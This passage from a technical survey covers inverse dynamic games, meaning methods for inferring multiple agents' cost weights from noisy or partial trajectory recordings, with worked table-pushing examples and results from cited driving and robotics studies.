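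The bound limits how far the estimated weights can be from those the algorithm would have returned given the exact strategy, which need not be the true weights. When each time step has its own weights, the equations always have more unknowns than conditions, so the same strategy can result from many different costs. The proof also assumes that small errors in the strategy don't change which weights are at their lower limit.

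Ren and Kamgarpour tried the method on simulated recordings of three cars crossing an intersection. With 100 recordings, the average error in the reconstructed states was 0.10, not much worse than the 0.07 they obtained from the exact strategy. With 20 recordings it was 0.47, probably because 20 is not far above the minimum. If each car has four state variables, a single action depends on 12 gains and a constant, so even noise-free data would require at least 13 recordings.

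Those numbers are practical in a warehouse, where the same robots may repeat the same maneuver all day, but a car that meets another agent for the first time at an intersection has only one incomplete recording of it.

### When a small residual is good evidence

All these methods choose costs by how well the data satisfy some equations, but a planner needs a model that reproduces and predicts movement well. In *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods*, Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024) call the residual of these equations trustworthy if the weights that minimize it also minimize the trajectory error. They derive three necessary conditions for this in the open-loop method.

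First, the optimality conditions have to be both necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium. The true weights may have a nonzero residual if the conditions aren't necessary, and wrong weights may have a residual of zero if they aren't sufficient. In the table game, for instance, the weights q1 = −1 and r1 = −1 satisfy the first player's optimality condition exactly at the recorded push. But these weights give the negative of the player's true cost, so the recorded push maximizes that cost instead of minimizing it. Fixing r1 at 1 excludes this case.

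In larger games the failure can be harder to see. Karg and colleagues simulated two robots whose paths crossed, using known features and weights. They rewrote the cost on the final positions as a cost that accumulates along the way, and in that form the optimality conditions were no longer sufficient. The fitted weights had a residual of about 10⁻⁷ but a trajectory error of about 2,800, although the true weights would have brought that error close to zero. When they required the weights on final position to be at least 500, the residual rose to about 0.003, but the trajectory error dropped to about 13.

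The second condition is that the observer knows the right features, meaning a set of features that can reproduce the recording exactly for some choice of weights. Karg and colleagues show why with a single agent, a double integrator. This is a point mass on a line, pushed by a force u, with position p and velocity v. It starts at p = 1 with v = −1, and over six seconds it minimizes the accumulated cost

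u² + 2p² + v².

When the model included all three features and the weights on u² and v² were set to their true values, the residual and the trajectory error both reached their minimum of zero at a p² weight of 2. Karg and colleagues then left p² out of the model and varied the weight on v². Clearly different weights minimized the two errors, and the weight that minimized the residual produced a trajectory that didn't follow the trend of the recorded one.

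If the cost has no position term, the optimal motion is to brake, and the weight on v² only determines how far the mass coasts before stopping. Some weights let it coast to roughly the right place, but the residual measures how far the recorded forces deviate at each moment from those the incomplete cost would require along the recorded path, not where the mass ends up.

The two-push table game behaves similarly when play is open-loop and the observer leaves out the cost of the table's position after the first push. A player who cares only about the final position would push equally hard both times, but the first player pushed by 0.452 and then 0.129. Minimizing the residual, with the costates computed exactly, gives ratios of 2.25 and 1.13 for the two players. Minimizing the sum of squared errors in all positions and pushes gives 6.4 and 3.4. Both fitted models predict that the table will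 be more than 0.5 from the mark after the first push, but the recorded distance was 0.32.

The third condition is that the search excludes the trivial solution with all weights at zero.

The gain-first method has a partial advantage here. In the infinite-horizon games that Inga and colleagues study, the Riccati equations are necessary and sufficient for a feedback equilibrium, provided that the strategies keep the system stable. But a quadratic cost can still leave out something the agents care about, in which case the same doubt applies to the fitted weights.

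### Testing a cost model and refitting it

Suppose a researcher lists features for how drivers merge, fits the weights by minimizing the residual, and finds that the model's trajectories look nothing like the recordings. Rejecting the features would be premature, because different weights on the same features might have reproduced the recordings well, and the residual method might have missed them. Adding features until the fit improves isn't safe either. Karg and colleagues point out that the residual minimizer may keep missing a good fit even after the list contains everything it needs.

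The researcher wants to use the residual to find out whether the features are right, but the residual is trustworthy only if they are. Karg and colleagues conclude that the residual method can't validate a proposed cost model.

A direct method avoids the circularity by minimizing the trajectory error itself. It guesses the weights, computes the equilibrium, compares the result with the recording, adjusts the guess and repeats. If the error remains large, the model is inadequate, assuming that the search found the best weights. The direct method is much slower than the residual method. When Karg and colleagues fitted recordings of people steering simulated robots, the direct method took 73 minutes per recording on average, and the residual method took 0.55 seconds.

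That gap suggests using the two methods at different stages. A researcher can spend hours on the direct method once, to find features that reproduce people's behavior closely enough for the application. When a robot later encounters a new person, or detects that a familiar one has become more cautious, it can keep those features and refit only the weights by minimizing the residual.

Karg and colleagues support this with a version of the double integrator that keeps the correct features but adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the states and the force. No weights could reproduce the noisy recording exactly, but the weights that minimized each of the two errors were close together and produced nearly identical trajectories.

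This is one example with one agent, and the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so even a validated model doesn't guarantee that a particular refit will be good. A robot can at least catch bad failures with little computation. It can solve the forward game once with the new weights, compare the result with what it has just recorded, and keep the old weights if the new ones do worse.

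## Fitting weights to noisy and partial observations

The residual method needs every state and action, so an observer with only noisy positions from a camera would have to reconstruct them before fitting the weights. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) proposed estimating the weights, states, actions and costates together instead. In 2023, Peters and colleagues extended this joint method to interactions still under way.

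### Estimating everything at once

Write G(x, u, λ; w) = 0 for the optimality conditions of all players together with the dynamics. If the sensor noise is Gaussian, the joint estimation problem stated earlier becomes a least-squares problem with constraints:

minimize Σt (y(t) − h(x(t)))ᵀ V⁻¹ (y(t) − h(x(t))) over w, x, u and λ, subject to G(x, u, λ; w) = 0.

Here h turns a state into the reading a perfect sensor would give, for example by keeping the positions and headings and dropping the speeds. V is the covariance of the noise, so more accurate readings have more influence on the fit.

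The residual method keeps the recorded trajectory fixed and allows small violations of the optimality conditions. The joint method enforces those conditions exactly but lets the estimated trajectory differ from the readings. In the joint method, the observations appear only in the sum that measures this difference, so a missing reading removes a term from the sum without changing the constraints.

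The two-push table game with open-loop play shows how the constraints correct noise. If the table is at x2 after the first push and x3 after the second, the optimality conditions are

ui(1) = −(qi/ri)(x2 + x3) and ui(2) = −(qi/ri) x3.

Dividing a player's first push by their second removes the weights, so both players must ease off by the same factor. With the usual numbers, each pushes 3.5 times as hard the first time as the second. If noisy readings suggest a factor of 3.2 for one player and 3.9 for the other, the dynamics alone would allow that, but no weights can explain both. The joint method therefore adjusts the estimated pushes and positions until the factors agree.

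### The product of weight and state

This flexibility makes the optimization harder. Suppose the dynamics are linear with matrix A, and player i's cost on the state is wi x(t)ᵀ Qi x(t)/2 with a known matrix Qi. The costate condition is then

λi(t) = wi Qi x(t) + Aᵀ λi(t+1).

The weight wi multiplies the state x(t). The forward problem takes the weight as given and the residual method takes the state as given, so in both cases the equation is linear in the remaining unknown. In the joint method both are unknown, and as Peters and colleagues point out, this makes even the simplest linear-quadratic inverse game nonconvex.

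The fitting problem is not convex, so a solver can get stuck in a local minimum. In a convex problem, the average of two points that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them. In the one-push table game with r1 = 1, the first player's condition is u1 + q1 x2 = 0. One solution is q1 = 1, x2 = 0.4 and u1 = −0.4. Another is q1 = 4, x2 = 0.1 and u1 = −0.4, with the second player pushing by 0.5. Their average has q1 = 2.5, x2 = 0.25 and u1 = −0.4, which violates the condition because the first player would have to push by 0.625 instead of 0.4.

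Car dynamics add a second product of unknowns. A car's direction of motion depends on its heading, so the costates multiply derivatives that contain unknown states.

The solver therefore needs a good starting guess. Peters and colleagues compute one by smoothing, which means maximizing p(y | x, u) subject only to the dynamics. This gives the physically possible trajectory that best fits the readings, even if no sensible driver would choose it. They then add the equilibrium conditions and let the solver adjust everything, including the smoothed trajectory.

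In the earlier misreading, the observer records pushes of 0.4 and 0.2 but a final position of 0.5. If the three readings are equally noisy, smoothing spreads the discrepancy of 0.1 evenly over them, which gives pushes of about 0.367 and 0.167 and a final position of 0.467. The second stage changes nothing in this game, because any two pushes toward the mark are in equilibrium for some pair of ratios. The estimated ratios are 0.79 and 0.36, no better than the 0.8 and 0.4 from the residual method. Joint estimation can correct errors only if the equilibrium conditions restrict the trajectory more than the dynamics do, as they do with two pushes.

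### Results on 880 noisy recordings

Peters and colleagues judge the estimated weights ŵ in two ways. The first is the cosine measure described earlier:

Dcos = 1 − (1/N) Σi (wi · ŵi) / (‖wi‖ ‖ŵi‖).

For the second, they solve the game with the estimated weights and average the distance between the resulting positions p̂i and the true ones:

Drec = (1/(NT)) Σi Σt ‖p̂i(t) − pi(t)‖.

The cosine measure can be small even when the errors are sizable. The ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 in the table game are both 20 percent too low, yet Dcos is only about 0.005. The predicted final position is off by 0.055, or 14 percent.

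In the main experiment, two simulated cars had to avoid each other on the way to their goals. Peters and colleagues computed the equilibrium for fixed weights and generated 40 random observation sequences at each of 22 noise levels. Each estimate used a single 25-second recording, since an observer rarely sees the same scene twice. The observer measured the full state of both cars in one version and only their positions and headings in the other, and never saw their actions. They gave the residual method the smoothed trajectory to make it usable here.

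Without noise, both methods recovered the weights even when the speeds were missing. As the noise grew, the residual method got worse quickly, especially without speeds, while the joint method's errors grew slowly. Only the residual method produced the unusable games described earlier.

In a second experiment with five cars on a highway, hiding the speeds barely changed the residual method's weight error but clearly increased its trajectory error. Peters and colleagues explain that some weights affect the motion much more than others, and the residual doesn't account for this. The joint method minimizes the distance to the observations, so it penalizes errors in the influential weights more.

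These results show that the method is robust to noise under favorable conditions. The simulated cars were in exactly the kind of equilibrium the method assumes, the observer knew all the features, and the 880 recordings came from a single set of weights. The results don't show how well the method works for a variety of drivers, or for drivers who aren't in equilibrium.

### Explaining an early swerve

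The joint method's advantage is largest when the observer has seen only the beginning of an interaction. Peters and colleagues gave both methods the first 5 to 15 steps of a 25-step game, with 40 noisy sequences for each length, and used each method to predict the next 10 steps. The joint method's predictions from 5 steps were more accurate than the residual method's from 15.

One of their examples shows why. A car turns left early to avoid another car it will meet much later. The residual method evaluates the optimality conditions only at the observed steps, as if the game ended with the last reading. At that point the cars are still far apart, so only an extremely large weight on proximity can explain the turn. With that weight, the model predicts that the cars will rush away from each other.

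In the joint method, the constraints cover the whole game, including steps not yet observed. A modest weight on proximity is then enough to explain the turn, because turning reduces a cost that the driver would otherwise incur during the later encounter. The future part of the estimated trajectory also serves as the prediction.

The same thing happens in the two-push table game if the observer has seen only the first pushes, 0.452 and 0.226, which leave the table at 0.323. Treating the game as over gives ratios of 0.452/0.323 = 1.4 and 0.7, both 40 percent too high. An observer who includes the second push has three unknowns, the two ratios and the final position x3, and three equations:

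0.452 = (q1/r1)(0.323 + x3)

0.226 = (q2/r2)(0.323 + x3)

x3 = 0.323 − (q1/r1 + q2/r2) x3

The solution gives the true ratios, 1 and 0.5, and the correct final position, x3 = 0.129. But the observer needs to know that exactly one more push is coming. On a road, the observer has to guess how far ahead the drivers are planning, and a wrong guess will distort the estimated weights.

The residual method was faster in these tests because it solves a convex problem. To keep the joint problem from growing as time passes, Peters and colleagues limit it to a moving window. In a demonstration with five cars, the window covered the last 5 seconds of observations and the next 10 seconds of predictions.

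### Differentiating an equilibrium

Another approach is to have a game solver satisfy the optimality conditions, as the direct method does. Each guess at the weights then requires solving the full game, so it helps to know in which direction to adjust the weights.

The implicit function theorem provides that direction. Collect the states, actions and multipliers of the equilibrium in one vector z\*, and write the optimality conditions as F(z\*, w) = 0. These equations have to remain true when the weights change slightly, so

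(∂F/∂z)(dz\*/dw) + ∂F/∂w = 0, and therefore dz\*/dw = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w,

provided that the matrix ∂F/∂z is invertible. This is a system of linear equations, which the observer can set up after solving the game once.

For the one-push table game, write ai for the ratio qi/ri. The equilibrium condition is (1 + a1 + a2) x2 = x1, and differentiating it gives

dx2/da1 = −x2/(1 + a1 + a2) = −0.4/2.5 = −0.16.

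If the first player cares slightly more about the mark, the table stops closer to it. The derivative accounts for the second player pushing a little less in response. If the second player's push were held fixed, the derivative would be −0.2.

Suppose an observer knows that a2 is 0.5, sees the table stop at 0.4 and guesses that a1 is also 0.5. With this guess, the predicted final position is 0.5, and its derivative with respect to a1 is −0.25. To close the gap of 0.1, the observer therefore raises a1 by about 0.4, to 0.9. A second such step gives 0.996, close to the true value of 1.

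An alternative, called unrolling, is to differentiate through every iteration of the game solver. *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (2026) explains that unrolling uses a lot of memory, because it stores every intermediate step, and can make the gradients unstable. The implicit method needs only the final solution. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) notes that both approaches rely on a unique equilibrium. If two cars could pass in either order, the derivative describes only the order the solver found.

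### Adding limits on speed and distance

Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, applied the implicit method to games with inequality constraints, such as speed limits, lane boundaries and minimum distances between cars. Each constraint g ≥ 0 comes with a multiplier μ, and at an equilibrium

g ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0 and gμ = 0.

Either the constraint has no effect and its multiplier μ is zero, or the players are exactly at the limit. Adding these either-or conditions to the joint method would create a problem that few solvers can handle. Liu and colleagues leave them to a specialized game solver and differentiate its solution. If a limit is binding and μ is positive, the limit stays binding when the weights change slightly, so the quantity at the limit has a derivative of zero with respect to the weights. The implicit function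 theorem gives the remaining derivatives.

The derivative doesn't exist when a player has just reached a limit but wouldn't go past it even if it could, and the linear equations sometimes have no unique solution. Liu and colleagues have workarounds for both cases, but neither case occurred in 100 simulations of a two-player game.

In the table game where the first player can't push harder than 0.3, every ratio from 0.64 upward explains a push of 0.3. An observer who starts from a guess of 1 finds a derivative of zero and stays at 1, while one who starts from 0.5 moves up to about 0.64 and stops there. Both estimates fit the recording perfectly, so the result depends on the initial guess.

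Liu and colleagues built the method into a planner. At every time step, the robot compares the last ten observations, which cover one second, with the game's solution. Starting from its previous estimate, it takes up to 30 gradient steps to re-estimate the other agents' objectives and the state at the start of that second. It then solves the game from the present onward and carries out the first action of its own plan.

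They tested the planner in simulations of a car merging from a ramp, with 100 runs each for three, five and seven cars. The unknowns were the other drivers' target lanes and preferred speeds, which are numbers inside the features, not weights. One comparison method was the joint method without inequality constraints in the estimation step. The others were a game with fixed guesses, based on each car's initial lane and speed, and a planner that assumed the other cars would keep a constant velocity. With seven cars, the results were:

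| Method | Runs with collisions or collision count | Trajectory error | Objective error | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 1.89 m | 0.46 | 0.68 s |
| Joint method | 7 | 2.01 m | 1.93 | 0.63 s |
| Fixed guesses | 8 | 8.18 m | 2.44 | 0.03 s |
| Constant velocity | 43 | 3.07 m | none | 0.03 s |

The planner respected all the constraints when it used the joint method's estimates, so the difference in collisions between the first two rows comes from the estimates. Liu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but the counts are small. The two methods had zero and one collisions with five cars, and neither had any with three. The evidence for estimating objectives at all is stronger, at least in comparison with the constant-velocity planner, which had 28 collisions even with three cars.

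The planner was fast enough for its 0.1-second time step only with three cars. Liu and colleagues then trained a neural network to supply the initial guess, passing gradients back to it through the game solver. With seven cars, this cut computing time by more than 60 percent and made the results only slightly worse. They also ran the planner on a wheeled robot that followed another robot, and then a person, without knowing where either was going. In these tests, the planner took 0.035 seconds per step on average.

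### A solver for feedback games

The joint method and Liu and colleagues' planner both assume open-loop play. Feedback equilibria are harder to differentiate, because each player's optimality condition at one moment depends on how everyone will react later. The gain-first methods for linear-quadratic games avoid this difficulty by estimating the strategies from recorded states and actions. Li and colleagues developed a solver for nonlinear games that needs no recorded actions and can work from one incomplete recording. It starts with a guess for the weights and the starting state, and then repeats these steps:

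1. Solve the feedback game approximately. Linearize the dynamics around the current trajectory, replace each cost by a quadratic approximation, solve the resulting linear-quadratic game and simulate its strategies. Repeat until the trajectory stops changing.
2. Keep the last linear-quadratic game fixed and compute how the fit to the observations depends on the starting state. Move the starting state in the direction that improves the fit.
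3. Solve the game again from the new starting state, linearizing around the new trajectory.
4. Keep this new linear-quadratic game fixed and update the weights in the same way.

The process ends when the weights hardly change. In both updates, a line search chooses the step size so that the fit improves sufficiently.

Keeping the linear-quadratic game fixed makes the gradient approximate. Changing the weights affects the trajectory directly, through the costs, but it also shifts the path around which the solver linearizes. For example, if a larger weight on reaching a lane makes a car turn more sharply, accelerating will then move the car sideways more than before. Li and colleagues ignore this second effect because it is difficult to compute. In their tests, the average error still fell steadily over the iterations. In the table game, the gradient is exact because the dynamics are linear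 and the costs are quadratic.

They compared the feedback solver with the open-loop joint method on their highway example, in which one car guides another into a lane. The recording had 40 steps. In the version with incomplete data, the observer missed steps 11 to 19 and never saw the speeds. They generated ten noisy recordings at each of ten noise levels. The feedback solver's advantage, described earlier, held with both complete and incomplete data.

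They then added a third car that the second had to avoid, with a logarithmic penalty on closeness. This caused numerical problems for the open-loop method, so they added a small penalty on large weights. The feedback solver's cost estimates were again more accurate. Since all the recordings came from feedback play, we can't tell from these tests which algorithm handles noise better.

### Faster solvers and recorded traffic

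Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 builds on these methods. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) uses the same kind of noisy, partial observations but also estimates what the agents believe about one another. Jain and colleagues estimate probabilities for the unknowns instead of a single best value.

*Aerial GRIPPER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the gradient method so that a drone can catch a ground robot that tries to escape. The drone estimates the four weights that the robot places on reaching its goal, evading the drone, speed and effort. The implicit method normally requires inverting a matrix H of second derivatives. Chen and colleagues instead solve Hξ = ϑ for a single vector ξ, where ϑ describes how the prediction error changes with the robot's planned actions. They improve ξ step by step, and each step requires only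 the product Hξ, which a computer can calculate without forming H.

Their formula also holds the drone's plan fixed when it differentiates the robot's plan. In the table game, the same shortcut gives −0.2 instead of −0.16, which has the right sign but the wrong size. In their simulations it did little harm:

| Method | Time per step | Prediction error | Weight error (cosine measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
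| Chen and colleagues | 19.67 ms | 8.07 mm | 0.0021 |
| Gradient method with matrix inverse | 28.55 ms | 7.19 mm | 0.0016 |
| Joint method | 78.71 ms | 2.93 mm | 0.0585 |

The joint method predicted best but had the largest weight error, equivalent to an angle of about 20 degrees between the true and estimated weights, compared with less than 4 degrees for the other two methods. Chen and colleagues point out that different weights can produce similar trajectories over a short horizon, and that the joint method minimizes the trajectory error directly. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the gradient methods also minimize a trajectory error. Another possible reason is that the gradient methods change the weights only a little at each step, which averages out some of the noise.

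Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated agents. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a feedback game to recordings of 819 real vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. It solves the game by repeated linear-quadratic approximation, as Li and colleagues do, but searches for the weights without gradients. A statistical model predicts which weights are likely to reduce the error, the solver tries them, and the result improves the model. The search uses 56 trials per vehicle, each requiring a new solution of the game, so the method is suited to analyzing recordings, not to running in a moving car.

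The fitted games reproduced the vehicles' positions with an average error of 1.00 meter, compared with 1.46 meters for a standard rule-based traffic simulator fitted in the same way. A feedback game can therefore describe real driving fairly closely. But the model had up to ten adjustable parameters per vehicle and was given each vehicle's true destination, so predicting an unfamiliar driver is harder.

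## Checking whether several objectives fit equally well

A fitted game can reproduce a recording closely even when its weights are wrong, because quite different weights may reproduce it just as well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless for a planner, but some is dangerous. For example, two sets of weights may both fit everything two drivers have done so far but give different predictions of what they will do when one of them cuts in. An observer can often detect the ambiguity in advance from the recording and the equations of the game.

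### Features that a recording never exercises

Suppose two cars drive 500 meters apart, and the penalty on closeness falls to zero beyond a shorter safety distance. The drivers would behave the same whether the penalty's weight was 0 or 1,000. The recording therefore contains no information about this weight, and the estimate will depend on where the algorithm started or how it breaks ties.

To find such features, an observer can work out how a slightly different action at each moment would have changed the total of each feature, if everyone else's actions had stayed the same. Let Di be the matrix of these effects for player i, with one row for each action variable at each time step and one column for each feature. The optimality conditions for open-loop play then become

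Di wi = 0.

At an equilibrium, the weighted effects of any small change in action on the features sum to zero. If no action could have affected a feature, its column in the matrix of effects is all zeros, so its weight drops out of the equations.

Take the first player in the two-push table game with open-loop play, and treat the position after each push as a separate feature. The matrix is:

| | Position after first push | Final position | Effort |
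|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of first push | 0.323 | 0.129 | −0.452 |
| Effect of second push | 0 | 0.129 | −0.129 |

Each row adds up to zero if the three weights are equal, as they are in this game. The only other weights that give this result are multiples of these.

Molloy and colleagues turn this into a general test. They fix one of the K weights at 1 and remove its column. If the remaining K − 1 columns have rank K − 1, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the residual method gives unique weights. Two pushes pass this test with three features but cannot pass it with four, because a matrix with two rows can't have rank three.

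A matrix with enough rows can still fail the rank test. In the bird-avoidance game, readings at only the start and the end gave six equations for six free weights, but the rank was too low. This is probably because nothing a player does at the final moment can change the positions, so the last three equations don't constrain the weights.

Molloy and colleagues compare their rank condition to persistence of excitation, a requirement from adaptive control. A controller that learns a machine's properties while running it can tell those properties apart only if its inputs keep varying. The rank condition likewise fails if the recording is too short or the state never changes. Two drivers who are far apart and already cruising at their preferred speeds have no reason to act, so an hour of recording is no more informative than a minute.

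Their other version of the residual method estimates the costates along with the weights, so a low rank does not always mean that several sets of weights fit equally well. In the bird game, each player's matrix had 18 rows and a rank of only 12, but the weights were unique because all six free directions involved only the costates.

Passing the test means that one set of weights fits best, but those weights can still be wrong, for example if the observer left out a feature.

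### Small singular values

Noise makes almost any matrix full rank, so with real data an observer has to check how close the columns are to being linearly dependent. The singular values measure this. Each one corresponds to a direction in which the weights can change, and gives the size of the change in the residual when the weights move one unit in that direction. If a singular value is zero, the weights can move in its direction without changing the residual. If it is very small, a little noise can change the estimate a lot.

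This can happen with a logarithmic penalty on closeness. When two cars are 100 meters apart, the column for the proximity feature is nonzero but 20 times smaller than at 5 meters, so noise in the readings can easily hide it.

A one-player example from Molloy and colleagues passes the rank test and is still nearly hopeless in practice. A point starts at x = 1, chooses its velocity u directly, and over three seconds minimizes the accumulated cost

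u² + 5x² + 2xu.

The version that estimates the costates couldn't determine all the weights, but the one that computes the costates backward recovered them exactly from two readings, one at the start and one at the end. However, the singular values of its matrix are about 0.8 and 0.000003.

The product xu lets several objectives fit the trajectory almost equally well. Since u is the rate of change of x, the integral of xu over time is half the change in x², so its weight only acts as a penalty on the final position. The point ends within 0.002 of zero, where this penalty has little effect. An error of 0.001 in the last velocity reading would change the estimated weight, whose true value is 2, by more than 1.

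Methods that compute an equilibrium for each guess of the weights can be checked using the matrix of derivatives of the predicted trajectory with respect to the weights, which can be computed with the implicit function theorem. In the one-push table game, if the observer sees both pushes and the final position, the matrix for the two ratios a1 = q1/r1 and a2 = q2/r2 has singular values of 0.41 and 0.27. Dividing the noise by each singular value gives a rough error in the corresponding direction, so readings accurate to 0.01 determine both ratios to within about 0.04. If the observer sees only the final position, the singular values are 0.23 and 0, so the data cannot determine both ratios.

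The singular values depend on the choice of units. Measuring speed in kilometers per hour instead of meters per second changes the size of a column but not the information in the data. Before comparing singular values, it makes sense to rescale each weight by the size of error that would matter to the planner.

### Positions without actions

The zero singular value corresponds to the direction in which one ratio rises and the other falls by the same amount. As before, if only the final position is used, every pair of ratios on the line q1/r1 + q2/r2 = 1.5 fits equally well. These pairs include 0.75 and 0.75, as well as 1.5 and 0, for which the second player never pushes.

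With open-loop play, a longer recording of the table's positions doesn't help separate the two players' ratios. Each push depends on the same sum of future positions, multiplied by that player's own ratio, so the combined push depends on the ratios only through their sum. Every pair of ratios with the same sum therefore fits equally well, whether the recording covers one push or a hundred.

When each driver moves a separate car, an observer can compute each driver's accelerations from accurate positions over time, even without seeing the pedals. Hidden actions are a more serious problem when several agents act on the same object, such as two people carrying a table, or a driver and a lane-keeping system turning the same steering wheel.

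### Two different costs and one path

With feedback play, the positions in the two-push game contain more information, because each player's first push depends on how both will react later. Let S be the sum a1 + a2. Working backward from the second push gives

x3/x2 = 1/(1 + S)

x2/x1 = 1/(1 + T), where T = S + (S + a1² + a2²)/(1 + S)².

The second push gives S = 1.5, and the first then gives a1² + a2² = 1.25. The two ratios must therefore be 1 and 0.5, but the equations don't determine which belongs to which player.

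Li and colleagues use this game to prove that normalization doesn't always make the weights unique. They fix the effort weights at r1 = 1 and r2 = 2, as in the table game, and show that two pairs of position weights produce the same path. (A term in their printed formula is missing a factor of 4, which doesn't affect the result.) The players' feedback gains are:

| | q1 = 1, q2 = 1 | q1 = 0.5, q2 = 2 |
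|---|---|---|
| Gains at first push | 0.449 and 0.211 | 0.211 and 0.449 |
| Gains at second push | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Positions after each push | 0.340 and 0.136 | 0.340 and 0.136 |

The two players have exchanged roles. Recordings from other starting points can't show which player has which role, because the gains don't depend on where the table starts. More pushes can't show this either, because relabeling the players never changes the table's path. We could tell the roles apart by seeing which player pushes harder.

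Li and colleagues don't claim that every linear-quadratic game has this problem. In their example, both players move the same object in the same way, so they can trade places more neatly than two cars could. The example also shows a weakness of the singular-value test. Both solutions are isolated, so a small step away from either one makes the fit worse, and neither singular value is exactly zero. Because the test is local, it can't reveal a second solution elsewhere. The observer has to run the fit from several starting guesses and see whether the answers agree.

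The two solutions are also much less isolated in practice than in theory. Halfway between them, at q1 = 0.75 and q2 = 1.5, the positions are 0.342 and 0.137, which differ from the true ones by at most 0.0024. The smaller singular value at the true weights is only 0.0045, compared with 0.23 for the larger. If the readings are accurate to 0.01, all the weights between the two solutions fit about equally well.

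### Solution sets when every action is visible

Different costs can fit even when the observer knows every player's strategy exactly. Inga and colleagues describe all of them for linear-quadratic games that go on forever. In such a game, the constant gains Ki are all that even a perfect recording can reveal about player i's strategy. Inga and colleagues use one of the Riccati equations to eliminate the matrix Pi and are left with

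Ei θi = 0,

where θi lists all the entries of player i's cost matrices, and Ei depends only on the dynamics and on everyone's gains. The solution set consists of the vectors θi that satisfy this equation and keep the player's effort costly.

Counting the equations often settles whether the answer can be unique. There is one equation for each gain. Take two players, four state variables and one action variable per player, so each player has four gains. Player i's cost may include every product of two state variables or only their squares, and it may or may not include the other player's effort:

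| Terms in the cost | Unknowns | Equations | Free directions besides scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products, both efforts | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| All products, own effort only | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Squares only, both efforts | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Squares only, own effort only | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the four equations are independent. If they aren't, more directions are free. Inga and colleagues show that costs that include all product terms leave infinitely many solutions for any number of players and states. The weights can be unique only if the cost is restricted to squared terms, and recordings from the same setting can't confirm this assumption about people.

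Their simulated examples match this count of equations and unknowns. In the first, two players push a point mass, and each player's cost depends on the mass's squared position, its squared velocity and the player's own effort. This gives two equations for three unknown weights, so the weights are unique up to scale. In the three-player game, which has four states and two actions per player, the weights could still vary in one direction besides scale, even when the costs included only squared terms. The solution set computed from noisy recordings differed from the true one at every noise level, though the fitted weights still reproduced the motion adequately.

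Some of the freedom in choosing weights comes from terms like the product of position and velocity in the point-mass game. Velocity is the rate of change of position, so this product adds up over time to half the change in squared position. If the mass always ends at rest at the origin, the total depends only on where it started, so putting a weight on the product gives a player no reason to act differently. The analogous trick in reinforcement learning is called potential-based reward shaping.

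This kind of ambiguity does not affect predictions as long as the dynamics stay the same, because the extra cost is constant whatever the players do. It matters when someone interprets the weights as a description of what a person wants, or applies them to a vehicle with different dynamics.

### Caring about the outcome or about the other player's effort

The other player's effort creates a more dangerous ambiguity. Huang, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, show that a cost on another player's actions can always turn into a cost on the state without changing the equilibrium. If player j acts by uj = −Kj x, then

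ujᵀ Rij uj = xᵀ (Kjᵀ Rij Kj) x,

so player i can drop the matrix Rij and add Kjᵀ Rij Kj to the cost on the state. One person may push because they want the table on its mark, and another because they want to spare their partner the work. If the partner's rule never changes, they behave identically.

Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear–Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*. They study games in which random disturbances grow with the state and the players' actions, for instance because people move less steadily when they push harder. Unlike constant Gaussian noise, noise that depends on the actions changes the equilibrium strategies, because it makes acting risky. Günther and colleagues derive the Riccati equations for these games, prove that they are necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium,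 and again reduce them to linear equations in each player's weights.

Their example has one state variable and two players. The first player puts a weight of 2 on the squared state, 1 on their own squared effort and 0.5 on the other player's. In equilibrium the players' gains are 1.35 and 1.21. Each player has three weights and only one equation, so the solutions form part of a plane. With the first player's own effort weight fixed at 1, the equation works out to

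Q1 + 1.46 R12 = 2.73,

where 1.46 is the square of the second player's gain. The first player might put a weight of almost 2.73 on the state and almost none on the other's effort, or about 0.27 on the state and 1.69 on the other's effort.

To check the result, Günther and colleagues drew 1,000 solutions for each player and tested all one million pairs. Every pair satisfied the equilibrium conditions to within rounding error. Any solution for one player works with any solution for the other, because each player's equation contains the other's gains but not the other's weights.

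The difference appears when the second player leaves. The first player's gain should then rise from 1.35 to about 2.70 if they mostly care about the state, but only to about 2.03 if they mostly want to spare the other's effort. A robot sharing a task with a person could face this problem, since its own strategy changes whenever it replans.

Even a cost in the solution set may fail to predict the observed behavior. Günther and colleagues note that their method guarantees the observed strategies are an equilibrium for each solution, but not the only one. A planner that uses these weights to compute an equilibrium could therefore find a different one. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) addresses this by defining a solution as a set of parameter values together with one of its equilibria. A planner using this definition would store the agents' equilibrium along with their weights.

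### Convex sets, islands and empty sets

Huang and colleagues also prove that the costs that explain a given set of strategies form a convex set, so if two costs fit, any average of them also fits. This is consistent with the counterexample from Li and colleagues, which has two isolated solutions and no cost between them that fits exactly. In that example, the observer sees only the table's path, which two different pairs of strategies can produce. Each pair has its own convex set of costs, and these sets are separate. Seeing the actions would show which set applies, but if that set contains several costs, the actions would not distinguish between them.

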